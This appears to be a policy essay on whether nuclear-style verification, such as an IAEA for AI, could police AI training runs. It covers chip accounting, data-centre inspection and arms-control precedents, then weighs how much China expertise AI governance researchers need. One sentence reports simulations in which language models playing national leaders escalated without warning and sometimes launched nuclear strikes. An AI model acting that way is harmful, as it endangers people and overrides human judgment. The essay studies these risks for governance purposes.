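If a country's accounts don't add up, the IAEA asks for an explanation, counts again or requests a special inspection. If it still can't verify that the country isn't building a bomb, it can report the country to the UN Security Council. It doesn't need proof of a bomb program, though in practice it usually waits for fairly clear evidence. Verification cost about $150 million in 2022.

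The system has worked well at declared facilities. Baker found no known case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under these safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while the IAEA was inspecting their declared ones. Part of Iraq's programme was in buildings next to those that inspectors visited.

After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location and test surfaces for traces of nuclear material. More than half of the countries concerned have adopted it. The IAEA still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look, and its investigations can be slow. For 2021, it had not finished checking for undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 countries with both agreements.

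The original weakness came from an expert error. According to explanations that Baker collected, the negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, and that most countries could not master all the steps of making nuclear fuel. The first assumption failed in Iraq, and the second became less true as technology spread. Baker warns that the specialists who offer these explanations rarely cite evidence for them.

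### The case against copying it

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that inspectors could not contain AI because it is essentially software. Nuclear weapons require special materials, and even tiny amounts of these leave measurable traces. A trained model leaves no such traces, and anyone can copy it once its developer has released it. They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do. They would prefer a body that assesses research, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and rules for AI products similar to those for new medicines.

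In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn add that AI is useful in almost every industry, while the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, whereas a slightly better AI model usually brings only a slight advantage. Their main objection is that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, a scarce ingredient that suppliers can withhold. Advanced chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company makes most of them. But smugglers have taken many to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

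Another objection is that governments developed nuclear weapons, while competing private companies are developing AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats this point from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. It is the weakest objection, because the IAEA already inspects commercial power plants and the treaty banning chemical weapons covers private chemical companies. American chemical companies had a reason to accept that treaty, since exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year, according to a chapter in the Perry World House and RAND collection.

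The other objections are strongest against an agency that tries to control finished models, and weaker against one that monitors large training runs, which need thousands of chips in buildings with a lot of power. The objection about algorithms is still serious for monitoring training runs. While eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 20 years as it is now, a limit on computing would have to fall as developers learned to train equally capable models with less.

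### Who would enforce the rules

The IAEA can gather evidence of violations, but it cannot punish anyone, so governments decide how to respond. Wasil gives the example of Iran, whose secret nuclear programme came to light through whistleblowers. The IAEA carried out inspections and reported Iran to the Security Council, and sanctions followed. The sanctions led to a deal in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

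Wasil also examines the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which does similar work. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's membership rights for breaking the chemical weapons treaty. Russia, which can veto Security Council decisions, supported Syria, and the Council took no stronger action.

An AI agency that relied on the Security Council would have this problem from the start, because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have vetoes. The IAEA was also never meant to disarm the five recognised nuclear powers. Its closest equivalent in AI would be a system in which the leading countries kept their most powerful models and inspected everyone else.

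American and Soviet missile treaties are a better precedent for an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Baker includes three, signed from 1987 onwards. Each side told the other where its missiles were and sent its own inspectors to check, with quotas of 10 to 28 visits a year. There was no agency to report violations to. A country that caught the other cheating could leave, as the United States did after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile. The last of the three treaties, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

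### Which safeguards work for chips

Baker is more optimistic than the critics, but only about one approach. Chips would contain mechanisms that record how the chips are used, such as a log that would show if someone had tampered with it, and inspectors would check that the mechanisms were present and working. He compares the likely obstacles with those nuclear negotiators overcame. For example, companies may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear missiles.

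Baker's conclusion depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments starting with a limited system that they could expand. He calls an obstacle manageable if at least one nuclear agreement overcame something as hard. This is a weakness in his method, because an AI agreement might face all the obstacles at once.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, studied 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme. She asked how hard an AI version of each would be to build, who would have to cooperate and how long it would take. She takes no position on whether the world needs an AI equivalent of the IAEA. The IAEA compares what a country reports with what inspectors find and with other information, such as news reports and trade data, so a false statement has to match several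 sources to go undetected.

She rates one tool, a database of public information, as highly feasible for AI. The IAEA's version searches the web for nuclear keywords, adds new items twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts then check the labels. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by companies as moderately feasible. Compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre get a low rating because no authority exists to demand them.

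These ratings measure how easy a tool would be to introduce, not how much it would prove. The public database would help people notice new data centres, but a government hiding a project would try to keep it out of the news. The hardware list is harder to get but much closer to what an agreement would need.

The table sets the main nuclear safeguards against what they could do for chips.

| Nuclear safeguard | Version for computing | Would it work? |
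|---|---|---|
| Declaring facilities | Declaring large data centres | Yes, if governments agree |
| Accounts of uranium and plutonium | List of chips with serial numbers | Yes, for the chips but not for models |
| Checking a building against its plans | The same | Yes |
| Seals and cameras on stored material | Seals and cameras on racks of chips | Partly: they show that chips stayed, not what they did |
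| Guards checking what leaves a missile factory | Guards at a data centre | For chips, but not for models, which can leave over a network |
| Testing surfaces for nuclear traces | None | No |

Most of the failures have the same cause. Plutonium in a sealed container does no harm, so inspectors only need to know that it is still there. A chip can train a forbidden model without leaving its rack, so inspectors also need to know what it has been computing. Companies and governments want to keep that secret more than anything else about the chip.

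### Inspecting one data centre

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the national-security site War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements, not scientific ones, about how much doubt to accept to let in fewer possible spies. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests.

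Daley expects the same conflict over AI, and imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size before it starts. To illustrate what inspectors would have to ask for, suppose the limit is 10²⁶ calculations and Chinese inspectors visit an American data centre with 20,000 H100 chips (both numbers are invented). The operator says the site has only run finished models for customers.

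The inspectors start with the operator's list of chips. If the operator had secretly moved 1 per cent of them to another site, a random check of 230 serial numbers would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99²³⁰ ≈ 0.90). That matches the lower end of the IAEA's standard for plutonium. The inspectors also walk through the building with its plans, because checking a list can't reveal chips that aren't on it.

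From the count alone, inspectors can work out that 20,000 of these chips, running at 40 per cent of full speed, would need about 145 days to reach the limit. If they came every three months, at least one visit would fall during any forbidden run confined to this site. But they would have to recognise the run, and busy chips look much the same whatever they are doing.

The inspectors therefore ask for records of chip use, which show that 12,000 chips ran steadily for 60 days. Even if all of that was training, it would total about 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations, a quarter of the limit. If the site was working alone, it complied. But four such sites could have shared one run and reached the limit together. To rule that out, the inspectors would want to see the traffic between sites or the work itself.

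Each request reveals more than the answer to the inspectors' question. The right-hand column is based largely on Daley's list of what a monitor could learn.

| Inspectors see | What it tells them about the limit | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| List of chips | The most that the site could compute | How much computing the country could mobilise |
| Connections between chips | Whether they could train one model together | How the company builds its clusters, and their weak points |
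| Records of use | Whether many chips worked together for weeks | The pace of experiments and how often equipment fails |
| The work itself | Whether it was training, and how much | Training methods, and work for the military or intelligence agencies |

Nuclear inspectors dealt with similar problems by limiting what they observed. During some missile inspections, the host country put flexible covers over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile emitted.

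An equivalent for the data centre would be a device that reported only whether any run had passed the limit, including runs shared with other sites. Daley calls this requirement "filterability". The American operator would also need to be able to check exactly what information left the building. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley considers the approach unproven against a hostile state.

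Even very short reports can reveal information. A long series might show how often the company runs experiments, especially if Chinese analysts combined the reports with satellite images and job advertisements. The analysts could also keep the reports and study them later with better AI. Daley therefore thinks better analysis could make an agreement harder to reach. A government worried about such analysis will disclose less, the other side will have more doubts, and opponents of the agreement at home will use those doubts to demand more intrusive inspections.

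He proposes joint tests of what each method detects and what information it leaks, before governments settle their negotiating positions. Scientists took two decades to do this for nuclear tests, which would be far too slow for AI. Inspections would also need to be fast, because if inspectors discovered a forbidden training run after the company had finished and copied the model, the agreement would have given no warning.

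### Disagreements among the specialists

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study how technology affects arms control, reject an "IAEA for AI" in their chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's armed forces, but AI is used throughout both the economy and the military, and civilian and military uses often look the same. They think checking a foundation model, the kind of general model behind a chatbot, would probably require access to its algorithms and training data, and that the harm to security would "inevitably outweigh" the benefits.

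Baker thinks better technology could reduce that drawback. Daley relies on Vaynman's research but is less pessimistic about large training runs, because they happen in big, visible buildings. The three positions are partly about different things, since counting chips exposes much less than letting inspectors examine a model. But in the example above, counting chips could not rule out a training run split between sites, and the inspectors soon wanted the kind of access that worries Vaynman and Volpe.

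Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that the leading countries and companies form an "AI cartel". Its members would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for example with special chips or a hidden digital mark. Other countries would have to follow the same rules to buy the members' military technology. Companies might join because governments are valuable customers. A cheat could leave the mark off, so the cartel would still need audits. Vaynman and Volpe also say that the cartel could fail if the first country to build AGI gained a massive advantage over its rivals, which is the situation that many people who want an AI agency fear most.

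Other contributors to the collection disagree about whether slowing AI down would be safer. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do. A faster and more open race might therefore be more stable. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger because it encourages companies and countries to neglect safety. He wants common standards and ways to verify compliance. An agency that delayed AGI would help if Brundage is right, but it might prolong the uncertainty that worries Kreps.

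### What the two fields ask of each other

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, think that most of the nuclear and biological risks from AI fall in a gap between two ways of thinking about AI risk. Some people worry that AI will cause human extinction or escape control, and others ask whether a terrorist group or a weak state could use it to build a nuclear weapon or a dangerous pathogen. In the gap between these, AI might help a technically advanced country solve the last problems in building a bomb, or lead a nuclear power to misread a warning.

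The Arms Control Association published the article in its journal, but all three authors are scholars at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California. In April 2026 the centre brought together more than 100 people from governments, universities, weapons laboratories and AI companies at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers later published seven principles, one of which says that AI developers must help manage risks before they materialise. Shaw and colleagues want companies to consult governments and weapons experts before releasing powerful models, while restraint is still possible.

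Their description of the gap is a little unfair to AI governance researchers, some of whom were already working between the two extremes. Baker, for instance, gave two examples of rules that inspectors might check compliance with. One would stop training when a model became too good at cyberattacks, and the other would require safety measures for models in autonomous weapons.

Shaw and colleagues are frank about the problems in their own field, arms control. New START has expired, the treaty banning biological weapons still has no effective verification system, and the 2026 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, even after negotiators had removed every reference to AI from the draft. AI researchers looking to arms control for a working model will find many of its institutions in trouble.

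In *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, Jones (2025) makes a similar appeal to nuclear experts. He accepts that nuclear agreements can't simply be copied for AI, but thinks this is a reason for people with experience of them to help. He wants these experts to improve AI companies' policies for handling catastrophic risks, and to invite company staff to informal talks between rival countries. The European Leadership Network, a group of security specialists, published his commentary but takes no positions of its own.

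Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, ask AI researchers to lead the technical work on arms control for AI and to study deterrence and verification themselves. Missile inspectors could rely on physical measurements that both sides accepted, but no comparable test shows whether a military AI system will behave safely in a crisis, and arms-control experts can't invent one alone. In simulations that Fujimoto and Benz cite, language models playing national leaders sometimes escalated without warning, and a few launched nuclear strikes.

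They suggest limiting computing power only for military AI, which would spare the civilian industry. They have not yet tested their assumption that computing power indicates risk better in military systems than in others. Vaynman and Volpe's objection also applies to this proposal, because inspectors would first have to tell military computing from civilian computing in the same building.

Their paper also shows that people who write about arms control can be imprecise about it. The paper defines arms control for military AI as diplomatic frameworks that limit dangerous uses, then gives as a prominent example mutual assured AI malfunction, which is a threat, not an agreement.

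The specialists also differ on timing. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, such as telling other countries about research on military AI. Shaw and colleagues want companies and governments to agree on shared standards now. Horowitz and Kahn give the opposite advice in AI Frontiers, arguing that nuclear-style proposals take time away from more practical ones.

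Companies that want to follow Shaw and colleagues' advice may struggle to find the staff they need. Some have begun hiring people to think about the security consequences of their most powerful models, but Shaw and colleagues report that "the pool of qualified talent is shallow" and that employers compete hard for it.

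## How much expertise AI safety strategy needs

Specialists on China and arms control are scarce, so AI governance organisations have to decide which of their researchers should acquire this knowledge and which can rely on experts. The decision is difficult because learning Chinese well takes years, and some people in the field expect AI to transform the world within that time.

### Specialise, consult or distrust

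The clearest call for more specialists came in 2018, in 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*. It addressed effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways of doing good. 80,000 Hours thought the movement needed at least ten people who had spent three years or more living in China or studying its role in global problems, with about four of them working on AI. It expected that 30 or more people would have to try the career to get those ten. Its main argument was that China matters to almost every problem the movement cares about, yet organisations struggled to find anyone who knew both subjects.

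Ten is a modest target, and AI governance may already have reached it, since dozens of people in the field probably now work on China. But some of them may have less than three years of study. 80,000 Hours now says that whether it recommends a career in AI and China depends on how well the work suits the person.

The best argument for leaving most researchers as generalists comes from outside AI governance. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, claim that political forecasts stop improving once the forecaster knows roughly as much as an attentive reader of a good newspaper. If they are right, a generalist who follows China closely could predict its behaviour about as well as a professor, and would need to consult the professor only about particular facts. *The Limits of Expertise* (The Scholar's Stage, 2014) similarly recommends that laypeople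 defer to experts on facts but not on predictions.

Others suspect that established specialists may mislead because they discount rapid progress in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner came close to this view in *Situational Awareness*. He thought perhaps a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and at AI companies, understood what was coming, though he did not single out China scholars. A specialist who expects AI to remain an ordinary industrial technology might describe Beijing's present policy accurately but never ask how it would change if an American company announced superintelligence. The three specialists who in 2023 expected China to stay years behind show that this kind of error is possible.

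A specialist who is wrong about the speed of AI progress can still be right about how a Chinese ministry works. People who expect rapid progress have also made mistakes about China, such as assuming that Beijing has a national AGI project. 80,000 Hours warned in 2018 that organisations would find it hard to use a China expert who could not "speak the language of effective altruism". That may be true, but an organisation that listens only to experts who share its outlook will miss some of the people most likely to correct its mistakes about China.

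### What 15 China scholars advised

Some members of the effective altruism community interviewed 15 China scholars, 12 at universities and three at think tanks, about what makes research on the country good or bad. Most worked in the Netherlands, Denmark or Britain, and one worked in the United States. Their fields included history, law, anthropology and foreign policy.

The interviewers worried that poor work from their own community could become influential, as the early reporting on social credit had. Few people in the community worked on China, and those who did often chose questions that nobody else was studying, so outsiders were unlikely to catch their mistakes.

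Many of the scholars objected to sentences that begin "China wants" or "the Chinese believe". The Communist Party has more than 90 million members, and Xi Jinping cannot make every decision himself. Some disliked the urge to judge China as good or bad instead of trying to understand it. One was frustrated by student essays that used Confucianism to explain Chinese behaviour without data. Another warned against assuming that China must follow Europe, where growing wealth eventually led to competing political parties.

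A careful generalist could avoid most of these mistakes without knowing Chinese. For example, a researcher could replace "China is racing to AGI" with a claim about DeepSeek's founder or the State Council, then check whether the evidence supports the more specific claim.

Almost all the scholars thought Chinese was important for most research on China, but they disagreed about how much a researcher needs. One wanted researchers to be able to follow professional conversations. Another thought it was enough to hold everyday conversations and read the vocabulary of one's own subject. A third did not think advanced Chinese was necessary, because requiring it would keep many people from studying the country at all. The skills needed also depend on the work, since a historian mainly needs to read and an anthropologist mainly needs to talk to people.

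One scholar said that English sources are enough to understand existing research, but that adding to it almost always requires Chinese. Another, who advised Western politicians, relied mostly on the published work of established China scholars, an approach close to the generalist model. Most of the scholars doubted that machine translation or a Chinese-speaking assistant could fully replace knowing the language, because a researcher without it may not know which questions to ask.

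The interviews also suggest why few people master all the relevant subjects. One scholar had spent so long learning about China that they felt weaker in research methods than a trained anthropologist. A China specialist in AI governance would need to understand AI as well.

These interviews offer advice but are not a representative survey of the profession, because the interviewers mostly chose people they knew or people those contacts recommended. They also picked the quotations that interested them most. Scholars who have spent years learning Chinese have a reason to consider the language necessary. The interviewees were mainly describing how to do academic research on China, which is a different job from advising a government about AI.

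### How well specialists forecast

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who wrote the 2011 essay with Dan Gardner, has better evidence on one part of the question. From the 1980s until 2003, he collected forecasts from about 280 people whose work involved commenting or advising on politics and economics. He typically asked them to give a probability for each of three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

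Gardner and Tetlock give the total as about 28,000 predictions, while The Scholar's Stage quotes 82,361. The second number is almost three times the first, probably because it includes the probability of each outcome as a separate prediction.

Tetlock measured the calibration and discrimination of experts' forecasts. Calibration is whether events that a forecaster calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Discrimination is whether the forecaster gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts' forecasts were barely better than giving each outcome a one-third chance, and that they did no better in their own subjects than in other people's. The experts were also overconfident, since events they were 90 per cent sure of happened about 70 per cent of the time, as Tetlock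 says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

These results support the case for generalists less than they seem to, because the people who matched the specialists were experts in other subjects. Berkeley undergraduates also answered some of the questions and did far worse. The results therefore suggest that a political scientist who studies Russia might forecast Chinese politics about as well as a China scholar, but not that a software engineer could.

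How people thought mattered more than their credentials. Tetlock called those who explain everything with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who combine many ideas "foxes". Foxes forecast better and were quicker to admit surprise. When events went against their predictions, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59 per cent as much as their own earlier probabilities required, compared with 19 per cent for hedgehogs. AI governance could easily attract hedgehogs, such as a China scholar who explains every policy by the party's desire for control, or an AI researcher who explains every policy by the race to superintelligence.

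Hedgehogs' errors partly cancel out. Collins reports that the average of all their forecasts was more accurate than 95 per cent of individual hedgehogs. A generalist who relies on outside advice should therefore ask several specialists, preferably ones who disagree.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) later found a subject on which specialists did have an advantage. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group had also predicted changes to national borders. The table gives the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Zero is perfect, and always answering "50 per cent" would score 0.25.

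| Subject | Specialists' error | Non-specialists' error |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

On nuclear weapons, the proliferation specialists' error was about 40 per cent lower than the non-specialists', and they exaggerated the danger less. On borders, the difference was too small to be meaningful.

The study was small, with nuclear specialists making up only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues also tested how far the result depended on luck. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired the bomb by 2022, but disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

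It is unclear whether forecasting Chinese AI is more like forecasting nuclear weapons or border changes. Data centres and chip factories take years to build, as nuclear programmes do, and specialists know what signs to look for. But Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately studied things that change slowly, and AI models change quickly.

### What else specialists know

Specialists do more than forecast, and many of the mistakes that better expertise would have prevented had nothing to do with the future. It took no forecast to find out that China had no national social credit score, or for the deterrence scholars at RAND to notice that threatening to strike first is different from threatening to retaliate. Tetlock himself told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options.

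The Scholar's Stage gives an example from China. Several officers had become known for belligerent public comments, and analysts disagreed about whether they spoke for the military leadership. To judge this, an analyst had to know the officers' careers, the structure of the armed forces and how the military deals with the media, and had to read the interviews in Chinese. A generalist with an excellent forecasting record could not have joined the debate.

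Specialist knowledge does not always require formal credentials, though. The same essay describes how Eliot Higgins, a blogger with no qualifications in the subject, used photographs and videos to identify the munitions in a 2013 chemical attack in Syria and link them to government forces. An AI governance researcher could similarly become the best-informed person on a narrow Chinese topic, such as the registration of chatbots, without becoming a general China scholar.

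### The cost of learning Chinese

The US government has trained enough diplomats to know roughly how long it takes to learn Mandarin. The State Department's *Language Incentive Pay (LIP)* (2023) gives the normal length of full-time study to reach each target proficiency level, on a scale from 0 to 5. The dates below are for someone who starts on 1 December 2026 and takes no holidays.

| Target | Weeks | Finish |
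|---|---|---|
| Speaking 2, reading 1 | 32–36 | July or August 2027 |
| Speaking 2, reading 2 | 44 | October 2027 |
| Speaking 3, reading 3 | 88 | August 2028 |

Reaching the highest of these targets takes 30 weeks in French. An archived U.S. State Department page puts the 88 weeks at 2,200 hours of classes. Some diplomatic jobs require even more. *Language Testing Reforms*, from the diplomats' professional association, AFSA, lists level 4 as the department's highest requirement.

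80,000 Hours estimated that a full-time student can become conversational in 6 to 18 months, but that formal written Chinese takes at least several years. The longer estimate is more relevant to AI governance researchers, who mostly need to read. The 2018 guide put university courses at $300 to $500 a month and living costs in Beijing at about $1,200. At those prices, the State Department's 88 weeks of study would cost $30,000 to $35,000, plus lost salary. The courses offered about three hours of classes a day, whereas the State Department's figures imply five, so reaching the same level would probably take longer than 88 weeks.

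Whether this is too slow depends on which AI forecast is right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later median dates for AGI, 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records.

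| Forecast or target | Date | Time left after the 88-week course |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | About 4 years |
| Superforecasters, AGI | 2047 | About 19 years |
| Experts, AGI | 2050 | About 22 years |

These dates refer to different things. OpenAI's date is a company goal, while the institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's medians also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute has said that its median expert seems to be underestimating progress substantially, so the dates in the last two rows may be too late.

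The course is worthwhile for someone with a 20-year career ahead if the later dates are right, but if the earliest are right, OpenAI's automated researcher would start work before the student finished the course. Such a system could probably also translate Chinese well, which would make some of the student's new skill less useful. Governments would still have to deal with each other, though, and might badly need people whom both sides could talk to.

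### Hiring a specialist instead

An organisation in a hurry could hire someone who already knows China and teach them about AI. This training has no official length, but Schneider thinks CSET's Saif Khan mastered semiconductor policy within two years. If so, a China scholar who only needed to follow debates about model testing should need less time. Even if the training took a full year, a specialist hired in December 2026 would be ready in December 2027, eight months before the language student finished. The specialist would also already know how ministries work, which the student would still have to learn.

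However, hiring doesn't create new China specialists, and the organisation may just take one from a university or a government. It could reduce this problem by recruiting junior people, since in 2022 there were more candidates for jobs on China than openings.

A team with both a China specialist and an AI researcher costs more than one salary, but each can correct the other's errors. The specialist can point out that a quoted official has no authority over AI, and the researcher can ask whether the specialist's conclusion would still hold if AI progress were much faster than expected. The specialist needs to join before the team settles on its argument, because it is hard to fix a badly chosen question by checking the translations at the end.

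The team could also record and score its members' predictions. Tetlock and his colleagues suggest that rival schools of thought agree in advance on bets over the issues that divide them. For example, a specialist who expects slow progress and a colleague who expects fast progress could each write down how far behind Chinese models will be in a year, and on which tests. After several rounds, the organisation would have some evidence of whether its specialists discount AI progress.

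### Reasons not to specialise

80,000 Hours recommends a career in China and AI to some people, but gives several reasons against it. The main one is that most people who take this path will probably have little impact. To make a large difference, a specialist must be in the right position at the right time and have the judgement to push decisions in a good direction. AI must also turn out to have very large benefits or dangers, and cooperation must be possible but not inevitable. If, for illustration, each of these four conditions had an independent 50 per cent chance, all four would hold about 6 per cent of the time. The career could still be worthwhile if success mattered enough.

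A specialist can also do harm. 80,000 Hours warns especially against acting alone, because one person's mistake could damage the whole field, and against compromises that help someone misuse AI. Poor translations can also cause trouble. The first Chinese name for effective altruism implied great self-sacrifice and sounded like a foreign political ideology, and one possible translation of "existential risk" closely resembled the title of a computer game. Similar mistakes in a treaty proposal could do more damage.

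The remaining reasons are political. Time in China may complicate a later job in a Western government, and a think tank can lose access to China through sanctions, as MERICS did. Specialists bear most of these risks, while everyone benefits from better advice, so an organisation that wants staff to take this path has a reason to pay for part of it.

### Matching the knowledge to the task

Different kinds of AI governance work need different levels of expertise. The State Department does not set language levels for this kind of research, so the matches below are approximate.

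| Task | Knowledge required | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a Chinese policy | Who issued it, whether it is binding, and a reliable translation | A generalist, with a specialist to check crucial wording |
| Interpreting a new document | Reading at level 3 or above, and knowledge of earlier documents | A China specialist, with help on technical terms |
| Designing an agreement | Verification, AI hardware, and what Beijing might accept | A mixed team |
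| Advising negotiators | Speaking and reading near level 4, and experience of government | Someone who already has this background |

A generalist can safely write that the latest Five-Year Plan encourages work on *tongyong rengong zhineng*, as long as the sentence gives both possible translations. But if the argument depends on the phrase meaning AGI, a specialist should check the argument first. A specialist also has to be the first to read a new document, because a generalist would not know what was missing from it or what had already appeared in an earlier plan.

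Designing an AI agreement with China takes more than one discipline. An arms-control specialist might propose inspections that could not detect a training run split between data centres. An engineer might solve that problem with a device that Beijing would never allow in its data centres. Each can learn some of the other's subject, but they would probably save time by working together from the start.

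Advisers to negotiators have the least room for error. A researcher has time to compare the Chinese and English versions of a text and ask a colleague about a difference, but an adviser may have to notice within minutes that the English draft commits both sides to "thresholds" and the Chinese draft does not. An 88-week course would not prepare a beginner to do that, so governments and AI companies that expect to need such advisers by 2028 will mostly have to find them among people who already speak Chinese.
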